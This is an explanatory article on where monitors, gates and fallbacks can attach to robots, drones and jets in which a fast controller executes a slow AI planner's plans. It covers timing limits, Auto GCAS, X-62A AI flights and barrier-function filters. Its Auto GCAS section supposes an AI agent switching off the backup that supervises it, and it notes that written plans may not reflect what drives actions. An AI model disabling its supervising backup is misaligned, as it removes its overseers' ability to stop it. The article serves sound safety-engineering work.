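# Where oversight can attach when a fast controller executes a slow reasoner's plans

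## Slow planners, fast controllers and the time a monitor has

In hierarchical control, one component decides what a machine should do and another works out how its motors should move. Many recent robots, driverless cars and drones use a large neural network, the planner, for the first job and a smaller, faster program, the controller, for the second. The planner is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in pictures and text and produces text. It makes a new decision a few times a second or less, and the controller turns the latest decision into motor commands, which it updates twenty to a thousand times a second. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, and many VLAs contain their own slow and fast parts.

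Oversight of such a machine means that a person or another program can read what is going on inside it and correct or stop it. A check on the planner's decisions has time for careful judgement, but the controller may issue hundreds of commands between two decisions, and the check covers none of them. Checking every command leaves only a few milliseconds for each, which is too little time for a large model to work out what the robot is doing and why. An attachment point is any place where an overseer can read or change a signal, and the choice of attachment point largely determines which errors the overseer can catch and how late.

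### Why control is split

A two-legged robot that starts to tip, or a robot hand that closes on a wet glass, needs a corrected command within milliseconds. Figure's *Helix*, the announcement of a control model for humanoid robots, states that "VLM backbones are general, but not fast." For example, 易 (2026) reported in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120 but took 18.56 seconds for each inference (one pass from input to answer). GR00T 2 Turbo, a small robot model from NVIDIA, predicts an action in about 124 milliseconds, roughly 150 times faster.

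Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimate the delay as the computing time of each part plus the time to move data between parts. For each operation inside the model, they count either the time for the arithmetic or the time to fetch the numbers from memory, whichever is longer. A bigger model increases both times, and running it on a distant server adds network delay to every exchange. They call ten inferences a second acceptable and a hundred high performance, based on cameras that deliver 24 to 60 frames a second. They checked their estimates against a carefully tuned version of π0, a VLA of about 2.7 billion parameters, which took 36.8 milliseconds per call with three cameras on a desktop graphics card, or about 27 calls a second. That is fast enough for picking up a cup, but far slower than the balance layer in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which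 runs at a thousand updates a second.

Faster chips may narrow the speed gap between planners and controllers, so roboticists now argue about whether the split will last. Jim Fan, who co-leads an NVIDIA robotics research group, addressed this at a conference in November 2026. According to 网易's *英伟达发布机器人基模GR00T 2，12月开源，Jim Fan：机器人要有自己的System 1* (2026), he said robots still need a dedicated fast model because they have to react sooner than a language task requires and keep working without a remote connection. NVIDIA has an interest in that answer, but a delay of 18.56 seconds is strong evidence for it.

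### How the two halves fit together

In the simplest design, the controller waits for the planner at every step, so both run at the planner's speed. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (Astribot Team, 2025) places most earlier designs in this group and describes an alternative in which the planner and controller run in parallel. The planner writes its output to a buffer one to three times a second, and the controller reads the buffer 25 to 30 times a second. Each planner output therefore steers about 8 to 30 controller cycles.

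Other designs fix the ratio of controller runs to planner runs in advance. *Fast-in-Slow* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs the controller four times for each run of the planner, because the robot's hardware could not host the two on separate graphics processors. *LaST₀* (2026) uses ratios of 2, 4 or 8, with the planner dormant between runs. *UniFS* (2026) gives representative rates of 1–5 Hz (times a second) for the slow half and 20–50 Hz for the fast half. It notes that the controller acts on outdated context when the gap is large, and that the split saves little computing time when the gap is small. *NebulaVLA* (2026) has a small gap, with a planner at about 10 Hz and a controller at about 20 Hz.

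The planner and controller can be parts of the same model. *Fast-in-Slow*, by Chen and colleagues, reuses the last few layers of the planner as the controller. *OneTwoVLA* uses one model that alternates between explicit reasoning and acting, to address the latency of separate systems and the poor match between the planner's instructions and the controller's abilities. *Fast-in-Slow* is harder for an overseer to inspect because its planner passes the controller activations from partway through the network.

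Plans also take different forms. Some are sentences, such as "pick up the cup", and others are program code. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes a trend of general-purpose AI agents writing interpretable code for robots. In the navigation model *ABot-N1* (2026), the plan is a point in the camera image to steer for, and the controller keeps tracking the last point until a new one arrives. Other planners send waypoints, which are positions that the hand or vehicle should pass through. Many send a latent vector, a list of numbers that carries information from one network to another but contains no readable text. *Libra-VLA* (2026) criticises such vectors as opaque and replaces them with coarse actions, which are rough directions of movement that the controller refines.

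A readable plan makes oversight easier only if the controller uses it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning or plan reflects what produces the action. In Astribot's design, the planner can write out its reasoning, name subtasks and draw boxes around objects, but the buffer that guides the controller holds embeddings, which are lists of numbers. An overseer who reads the text is therefore not reading what the controller receives, and the text may not reflect what produces the action.

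### One command, from instruction to motor

Suppose someone tells a household robot to move a glass from the table to a shelf. The command passes these points on its way to the motors, and an overseer can attach at any of them.

1. The instruction and a camera image reach the planner. An overseer can refuse the instruction outright.
2. The planner works out what to do. Some models do this in writing, as a chain of thought (CoT), and an overseer can read the text and object if it proposes, say, to carry the glass over a child's head.
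3. The planner issues a plan. If the plan is text, code or waypoints, an overseer can test it against rules before release. If it is a latent vector, the overseer first needs some tool that interprets the numbers.
4. The controller combines the plan with fresh sensor data and produces a path or a short run of actions. An overseer can check the path for collisions. It can also compare the path with the plan, and so notice a controller that goes its own way.
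5. Each action becomes a target for the joints. An overseer can alter the target before the motors receive it.
6. The arm moves, and sensors report its position and speed. An overseer can take command away from the controller and give it to a fallback, the action or controller that takes over after a veto, such as braking, hovering or pulling over.

A check placed later along this route has better evidence of what the arm will do but less information about what the action means. A program can check whether a sentence about a glass makes sense, but the sentence may have little to do with what the arm does next. A joint target is exactly what the arm will attempt, but it doesn't refer to a glass or a child, so a check at that point has to get the child's position from somewhere else.

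Engineers have developed several oversight methods for these points. In runtime assurance, a trusted component supervises an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it when needed, for instance by switching to a simpler backup. A safety filter changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep the system within safe states. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the system's state that is non-negative when the state is safe. Filters use it to compute which actions keep the system safe. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads the planner's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

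### Gates and monitors

An overseer at a given attachment point can act as a gate or a monitor. A gate must approve every plan or action before it takes effect. A monitor runs alongside the system and can interrupt a plan or action after it has begun.

A slow gate delays the robot, which has to wait for the verdict, while a slow monitor lets it travel further before the verdict arrives. A half-second wait at a gate is acceptable for a plan that will take ten seconds to carry out, but the same wait before each of 200 commands a second would bring the robot to a halt. A language model can therefore serve as a gate on plans, while a gate on motor commands has to rely on quick calculations about position, speed and force.

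Holding a command back can also cause harm. A factory arm that receives no new command can stay where it is, but a biped in mid-stride cannot. Conventional machine safety cuts the power and treats the unpowered machine as safe, but a walking humanoid without power falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap. The humanoid's safe state is a balanced stand, which depends on working software. If the order to stop arrives while the robot is on one leg, it generally has to complete the step first. Even a perfect gate on such a machine needs a fallback that still works after the gate blocks a command.

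### The timing condition

A monitor can prevent harm only if everything it sets in motion finishes in time:

$$T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{infer}} + T_{\text{send}} + T_{\text{fallback}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $T_{\text{wait}}$ is the longest wait between two observations, $T_{\text{infer}}$ is the time the monitor needs to reach a verdict, $T_{\text{send}}$ is the time needed to transmit the data and the verdict, and $T_{\text{fallback}}$ is the time the fallback needs to make the machine safe. $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the error to the injury or damage. The terms on the left take their worst-case values because an error can begin just after one observation and go unobserved until the next.

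*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the first part of this sum for a robot that reacts to sudden events. The reaction takes one inference time if the event comes just before an inference starts, and one inference time plus the whole interval between inferences if it comes just after. Events come at random, so reaction times are spread evenly between those two values. Safety engineers use a similar rule for component faults. In the version in *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), detection and reaction must both finish within the "fault tolerant time interval", the shortest time in which an unchecked fault could turn into a failure.

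Suppose a robot's hand is moving at 1 m/s towards something it should not hit, and a monitor takes one camera frame a second and needs 0.5 seconds to judge it. In the worst case, the hand travels 1.5 metres before braking begins, about twice the length of a human arm. Most arm movements would be over before the monitor had judged them. A gate running at 200 Hz checks every 5 milliseconds, or every 5 millimetres of travel, provided its calculation fits into that time.

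With the gate, most of the remaining distance is braking distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a stopping time of 0.15 seconds for a UR5, a common industrial arm. A robot hand that slows evenly from 1 m/s over that time travels another 7.5 centimetres. A fast gate therefore has to look ahead and reject a command while there is still room to brake. The same is true of cars, at higher speeds. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, Cheng et al. (2023) describe a car whose camera software misses an object. The car drives on until the monitor detects the mistake, and if that takes too long, full braking no longer prevents the collision.

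A faster monitor shortens only part of the time needed to stop a robot, and on a humanoid that may be the smaller part. Ding and colleagues used data sheets, settings and measurements to add up the delays for a Unitree G1 robot behind a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks it. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the input module takes up to 10, the safety computer up to 40, the radio link usually 30 to 39 and the robot's receiver up to 20. The mechanical stop takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. Their worst case is about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with the usual radio delay. If the radio link takes the full 192 milliseconds the system allows before treating it as lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

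A longer delay requires more floor space. Under ISO 13855, a protective device must stand at a distance $S = K \cdot T + C$ from the hazard, where $K$ is a person's approach speed (1.6 m/s for walking), $T$ is the total stopping time and $C$ is an allowance for how far a body part can reach through before the device registers it. A stopping time of 1.1 seconds gives about 1.8 metres before the allowance. The work cell measures 3 by 1.5 metres, and the robot may also be walking towards the curtain. Similar formulas apply to industrial robots in general. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for such robots, included the separation-distance formulas from ISO/TS 15066, a separate technical specification, in a normative annex.

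A monitor can also fail because its signals stop arriving. Ding and colleagues made the robot stop whenever the safety signal went missing. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve trials are few, but treating a missing message as a veto is a sound principle for any monitor whose link can drop.

### Action chunks

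Many VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before it calls the model again. Chunks make motion smoother and let the slow model run less often. Researchers distinguish the prediction horizon, the number of actions in the chunk, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before the next chunk starts. A chunk of 50 actions at 50 Hz lasts one second. It comes from a single observation, so the robot may carry it out in a scene that has already changed, as *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out. If the overseer checks only when the model produces a new chunk, the time between chunks becomes $T_{\text{wait}}$.

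One remedy is to compute the next chunk in the background while the current one runs. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, credits this method with cutting reaction time from 1,000 milliseconds to the 50–70 milliseconds that one chunk takes to compute. According to Lu and colleagues' analysis, that is the best case. An event that occurs just after a computation starts has to wait for the next one. At 50 Hz, with a computing time of 70 milliseconds, the robot must carry out at least four actions per call, so the worst case is about 150 milliseconds. *When to Switch* (2026) reports longer delays on a real robot, 271 to 372 milliseconds per call, including camera capture and network transfer.

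Shorter execution horizons can make the robot worse at its task, even though they look like the obvious answer. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the VLA π0.5 on tasks with moving objects, including picking cubes off a conveyor belt. An early training checkpoint did best when it executed 5 actions per chunk, but a later one did best with 15, which leaves three quarters of a second between fresh chunks at 20 actions a second. The later checkpoint barely moved at the start of each chunk, so when the researchers replanned sooner, it received almost the same image, produced the same slow start and stalled. The real-robot comparisons used only 15 to 20 trials per setting, so the exact optimum is unreliable. Still, a designer who tunes for task success may well end up with an interval that doesn't suit any overseer.

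Li and colleagues also tried using the model's uncertainty to decide when to cut a chunk short, but this never beat the best fixed horizon. Uncertainty was high when several actions were equally good, a case in which a new image makes no difference, and it could be low even when the object was about to move away. A monitor triggered only by the controller's uncertainty would miss the errors the controller makes confidently.

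A separate program can still check each action inside a chunk as the motors receive it. Chunking also makes the next second of intended motion available before it starts, so a gate can examine all of it in advance. But the gate relies on the same observation as the chunk, which goes out of date as the chunk runs, so the overseer also needs a second check during execution, with its own sensor data.

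## Fighter jets: switching to a trusted backup at the last moment

More than 600 of the US Air Force's F-16 fighter jets carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a check that runs during flight and uses its own data. It compares the aircraft's position and motion with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes the controls from the pilot, pulls the aircraft up and hands the controls back. It has been in service since 2014. Auto GCAS is a case of runtime assurance in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot, who may be unconscious. Air Force engineers have since let AI agents fly a modified F-16 under a similar arrangement.

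### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS follows a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi gave an early account in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), and Sha followed it with "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

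A Simplex system contains a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and decision logic that switches between them. A sorting program can work the same way. A fast, unproven routine sorts the list, a short check tests whether the items are in order, and a slow, proven routine sorts them again if they are not. An aircraft is harder to protect because nobody can undo a crash, so the decision logic has to predict harm and switch before it occurs.

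Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the check as a function. It takes the machine's current state $x$ and the command $u_{\text{des}}$ that the untrusted controller wants to send, and it returns the command $u_{\text{act}}$ that the machine carries out:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the backup could still prevent harm afterwards} \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

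Here $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's command. The untrusted controller can be a pilot or any program, including a neural network, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how it works. Engineers can replace that controller without verifying the backup again. In a robot with a slow planner and a fast controller, both would count as the untrusted part. The check would respond the same way to a bad plan and to a controller that had deviated from a good one.

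Some backups finish the task in a simpler, more reliable way. Others, including the one in Auto GCAS, only get the machine out of danger and then return control. An abrupt switch can strain the machine, especially if the logic switches back and forth near the limit, which wears out the moving parts. Auto GCAS avoids repeated switching by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a clear course. Other designs, including some robot arms, correct the command continuously instead of switching.

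### How Auto GCAS takes over

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. Fabara (2012) counts 34 F-16 losses or other serious accidents of this kind in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. An older system only warned the pilot, and an F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that its warnings usually came late and were sometimes false.

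Auto GCAS works in six steps:

1. The aircraft carries a digital terrain map and uses satellite positioning and its other navigation instruments to locate itself on the map.
2. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now. The F-16 has only one such manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up.
3. It compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer. While that path clears the terrain, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged.
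4. When the recovery path touches the buffer, the system takes control.
5. The jet rolls upright and pulls up. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre.
6. Once the jet is going to clear the terrain, the system ends the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

The prediction in step 2 is about the backup, so a pilot can dive steeply at a mountain without setting off the system, as long as a pull-up would still work.

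In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told the student to pull up, and the instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times for a recovery. Both warnings were correct, but the unconscious student could not act on them. Auto GCAS then rolled the jet level, pulled up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman Magazine*, estimates that the student was less than four seconds from death.

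Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure over 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

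Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That is easy to judge when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive, though even the Arizona student woke up during the recovery and pulled harder, according to Lockheed Martin. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground. A count of saves can't confirm that figure, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, other buyers have found the record persuasive. The US Navy is about to fit the system to two of its jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week.

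### The recoverable set

An aircraft 50 metres above the ground and descending at 100 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no pull-up can save it. A useful definition of safety has to exclude such states. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup can still avoid harm. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, let $C_A$ be the states in which no harm has occurred, and let $\phi^{u_b}(t;x)$ be the state the machine reaches if it starts at $x$ and follows the backup for $t$ seconds. The recoverable set is then

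$$C_S = \{x : \phi^{u_b}(t;x) \in C_A \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

The safe set depends on the backup as well as on the machine. A skilled pilot might escape from a narrow valley by turning, but a system that can only pull up has to treat the same position as unsafe. The viability kernel is the largest possible safe set, which allows for every manoeuvre the machine can perform. It is often too hard to compute for a complicated machine. Auto GCAS instead predicts one manoeuvre from the current state, which is much easier.

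A prediction can only cover a limited time, so it has to end in a state where the machine can safely remain. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so some designs have it circle in clear air instead.

For a simple descent, the condition is short enough to work by hand. If the aircraft is descending at speed $v$, the pull-up slows the descent at a rate $a$, and the system takes a time $T$ to react, then the height $h$ above the ground must satisfy

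$$h \ge vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce a force five times the aircraft's weight. One fifth of that force holds the aircraft up, and the rest slows the descent at about 40 m/s². A descent at 100 m/s therefore takes 2.5 seconds and 125 metres to stop, and every 0.1 seconds of delay adds 10 metres. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds. The speed in the last row is close to the average descent rate in the Arizona dive.

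| Descent rate | Height needed to level off | Added by a delay of 0.1 s | Added by a delay of 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 31 m | 5 m | 75 m |
| 100 m/s | 125 m | 10 m | 150 m |
| 200 m/s | 500 m | 20 m | 300 m |
| 270 m/s | 911 m | 27 m | 405 m |

A real jet needs more height than this because it has to roll upright first and swings through an arc when it comes out of a steep dive. Doubling the speed still quadruples the height needed for the pull-up but only doubles the height lost to a delay, so delay matters most for slow machines that can stop quickly, such as robot arms.

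The switch has to happen while the aircraft is still inside the recoverable set, because outside it the backup, by definition, cannot prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give a procedure for switching in time. Before passing on a command, the computer predicts the state the aircraft would be in at the next check. If that state is recoverable, the computer passes the command on. If not, it starts the backup at once, while the aircraft's current state is still recoverable. An aircraft that starts inside the set therefore stays inside it, whatever the untrusted controller commands.

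That proof assumes the prediction is accurate. Wind, weight and worn parts make a real aircraft behave a little differently from the model, and small errors grow as the prediction reaches further ahead. Designers can add a buffer, or compute a range of possible paths and require all of them to be safe. Either method makes the backup start earlier.

### Why it waits until the last moment

Auto GCAS could take over at a much higher altitude and leave more room for error, but its designers chose not to do this. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their work, and a system that kept pulling them up would make that work impossible.

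The designers therefore needed to know how late an attentive pilot would leave a pull-up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured each pull-up by its "time available", the number of seconds left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that doesn't count as a nuisance, because an attentive pilot would already have acted.

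In the 100 m/s example, an automatic pull-up has to start above 125 metres to work and below 275 metres to avoid being a nuisance. A monitor that runs once a second and takes half a second to produce a result could use up the entire 1.5 seconds between those heights before the pull-up began. Auto GCAS can act in time because its check is a calculation about the aircraft's path and the terrain.

One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off, leaving them without its protection. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. Hobbs and colleagues compare the system with lift doors, which can reopen unnecessarily without much harm because passengers can take the stairs. For low flying, F-16 pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection but interrupts them less often. They can also switch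 the system off, and having that option increased their trust in it.

The off switch lets pilots disable the system that supervises them. That may be reasonable for trained pilots, who have a strong interest in not crashing. It would be a poor design for an AI agent, because the agent could turn off the backup whenever it chose. The human operators of an AI-controlled machine would still need a way to turn off a faulty backup, and, like the pilots, they might use it if false alarms kept interrupting the work.

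### AI agents in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test different flight control systems. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, in Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA. In 2023, they fought simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE* describes as the first such tests in the air. The agents had taught themselves in billions of simulated runs, and they flew 21 test missions before the dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

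The Air Current reports that the aircraft has a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school upgraded the X-62A's computers for the AI flights but left the trips unchanged. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told the outlet that after a trip, things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He also said every test flight with the AI counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

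The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to an official account from Edwards Air Force Base. That account covers only the pilots' switch, so it doesn't establish how often the automatic trips activated. The team had also written safety rules into the AI's own software, and sometimes changed the flight control software within a day. According to a DARPA video described by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never broke the human norms for safe flight. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it leaves the backup largely untested, since a controller that flies safely rarely triggers it.

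The unchanged trips were also useful because an agent trained in simulation may behave differently in the air. DARPA (2023) reported that the first flights differed in some ways from the simulations, as its programme manager had expected. Limits on the aircraft's actual motion apply however the agent was trained, and they stay the same when engineers load a new version overnight.

In the X-62A, however, the last fallback is the safety pilot, so the trips only have to keep the jet stable until the pilot takes over. Auto GCAS has to complete its recovery without help, and so does the backup on an uncrewed aircraft, at every point in the flight.

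### Mission software and flight software

The Air Force is buying uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed ones. It awarded production contracts for two models, the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, in June 2026, according to the blog post *The Loyal Wingman Arrives* (2026). The programme separates mission autonomy, the software that chooses tactics and destinations, from flight autonomy, the software that keeps the aircraft in the air and carries out its manoeuvres.

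The split resembles Simplex, but dividing the work between two programs does not by itself create a safe backup. If the flight software carries out every command from the mission software, it is an ordinary controller under an ordinary planner. To follow the Simplex pattern, it would have to check each command, reject the dangerous ones and fly a safe manoeuvre of its own instead. Public accounts of the two aircraft don't make clear whether it does all of this.

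A closer match is VENOM, a programme in which AI agents fly six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) describes autonomy software that runs on top of unchanged core avionics, while a pilot commands the take-off and can override the AI. Keeping the avionics unchanged shortens certification, which is one of Simplex's practical attractions. But VENOM, like the X-62A, relies on a pilot in the cockpit.

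Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for uncrewed aircraft that would go further, with a separate monitor and backup at every level. The lowest level protects the aircraft's stability, and those above it check, in turn, the guidance commands, the waypoints and the allocation of tasks. It could catch a bad waypoint long before it led to a dangerous dive. The design would also need a definition of harm for each level, which is much harder to write for a task than for a dive.

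### The ASTM F3269 standard

Commercial aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't usually show that a large neural network meets this requirement. In 2017 ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269 to offer another route for uncrewed aircraft. The standard places the burden of proof on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so that a complex function can fly without meeting the usual requirements itself. The title of the second edition, published in 2021, covers aircraft systems in general, and Hobbs and colleagues say the edition also opens the way to filters that adjust commands instead of switching to a backup.

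F3269 allows several backups side by side, for example one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. Separate backups are easier to verify and upgrade, but two of them may need to act at once. One such system, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. It might therefore enter forbidden airspace to avoid a hill. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, and Lockheed Martin and the Air Force have developed one for ground and mid-air collisions. Hobbs and colleagues warn that integration adds a lot of cost and time.

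They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple, fully tested controller would do the job. The extra parts can fail, and they give attackers more targets.

### Where the method runs out

Runtime assurance needs a backup that works. Auto GCAS has an unusually good one, because rolling upright and pulling up almost always takes a jet away from the ground. The equivalent system for mid-air collisions needs nine manoeuvres, since the right escape depends on where the other aircraft is. For a household robot carrying a pan of hot oil, no single movement is safe in every kitchen, and a standard fallback such as braking can sometimes do harm.

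One way around this is to let an unverified program propose a new escape path at every step. A checker accepts the path only if a simulation confirms that it is safe, and otherwise the machine keeps the last path that passed. Nobody has to verify the program, but safety still depends on the checker and its simulation.

The monitor also needs accurate information about the jet and its surroundings. If the navigation instruments wrongly indicated that the jet was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added checks on the instruments and blocked all recoveries while a supporting subsystem has failed. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre, but it also removes the protection just when the pilot may have faulty instruments. A jet can use a map to locate mountains because they don't move. A robot has to find people and loose objects with cameras,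 often using another neural network, and its backup can't protect anyone it fails to detect.

The harm must also be definable in advance. The requirement that an aircraft stay above the terrain is a simple inequality, unlike the requirement that it attack the right target. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre was possible, not on whether a high-level command would leave the vehicle able to complete its mission. Auto GCAS would not stop a jet from flying to the wrong country at a safe height. Under a similar monitor, a fast controller could depart from its plan indefinitely, provided it stayed inside the recoverable set.

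The requirements forbid automatic recoveries during landings, because a landing jet is meant to reach the ground. They also forbid them during refuelling in the air and when the aircraft is too slow to pull up. Some dangerous situations are close to these exceptions. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two F-16 pilots who died in late 2014 after becoming disoriented, one of them on a landing approach. Whether Auto GCAS could prevent a crash like that depends on when it treats an approach as a landing.

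## Robot arms: correcting each action with a control barrier function

A robot arm clearing a crowded table may pass within a few centimetres of a bottle many times in one task. If a backup took over each time, as Auto GCAS does near the ground, the arm would rarely finish. A safety filter instead changes the command just enough to miss the bottle and lets the task continue. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a system that places such a filter between a VLA and the robot arm it drives. AEGIS uses a control barrier function to correct each action before the arm carries it out.

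### The barrier condition

Let $x$ be the state of the arm and its surroundings, and let $h(x)$ measure how far the arm is from harm, for instance the distance between the hand and the bottle. The safe set contains every state in which $h(x) \ge 0$. Because a moving arm needs room to brake, the filter also limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. $h$ may fall quickly when the arm is far from the bottle, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as $h$ does. If the condition holds at every instant, $h$ never drops below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which stays above zero, so an arm that starts in the safe set remains there.

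Many commands can satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the VLA asked for:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity within linear limits. A computer can solve a small one in about a millisecond. If the VLA's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the hand is heading for the bottle at an angle, the filter reduces the part of the motion that points at the bottle and keeps the sideways part. The filter needs no separate backup manoeuvre, but at least one allowed command must exist.

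### How often the filter has to run

Suppose a hand is moving straight towards a wall at speed $u$ from a distance $d$. Then $h = d$ and $\dot h = -u$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le \alpha d$$

With $\alpha = 5$ per second, the hand may approach an obstacle at 5 m/s from a metre away, 0.5 m/s from 10 centimetres and 5 cm/s from one centimetre. A larger $\alpha$ lets the arm work faster near obstacles but makes it brake harder. A hand that follows the limit exactly slows at $\alpha u$, which is 5 m/s² at a speed of 1 m/s. The UR5 arm that stops from that speed in 0.15 seconds slows at about 6.7 m/s², so it could stay within this limit, but not one with $\alpha = 10$, which would require 10 m/s².

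The derivation so far assumes that the filter updates the command continuously. A real filter reads the distance, sets a speed and holds it for a period $T$ until the next check. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that meeting the condition only at the moments of checking does not guarantee safety. In the wall example, the distance at the next check is

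$$d_{\text{next}} = d - uT \ge (1 - \alpha T)\,d$$

The hand is guaranteed to stay on the right side of the wall only if $\alpha T \le 1$. The table shows what happens with $\alpha = 5$ when the hand starts a metre from the wall and moves at 5 m/s, the fastest the rule permits.

| Checks per second | $\alpha T$ | Travel before the next check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.025 | 2.5 cm | safe |
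| 20 | 0.25 | 25 cm | safe |
| 5 | 1 | 1 m | stops at the wall |
| 1 | 5 | 5 m | hits the wall after 0.2 s |

The 1 Hz filter applies the same formula as the 200 Hz filter, and its distance reading is correct. It fails because a speed that was safe at the check stops being safe 0.2 seconds later. A slow filter could use a smaller $\alpha$. At one check a second, however, $\alpha$ could be at most 1, which would limit a hand 10 centimetres from an object to 10 cm/s.

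Breeden and colleagues derive the same limit for more general machines, with an extra margin for how sharply $\dot h$ can change between checks. The margin is zero in the wall example, but an arm swinging around a curved object needs it. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a small constant to the condition for the same purpose. AEGIS uses $\alpha = 10$ at 20 checks a second, so $\alpha T = 0.5$, which is within the limit, but it includes no such margin.

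A distance reading also takes time to arrive. If it is $\tau$ seconds old and the gap can close at a speed of up to $v$, the true distance may be shorter than the measured distance $d_m$ by $v\tau$. If the obstacle itself can approach at a speed of up to $w$, it will also move while the arm holds its command. The safe rule is then

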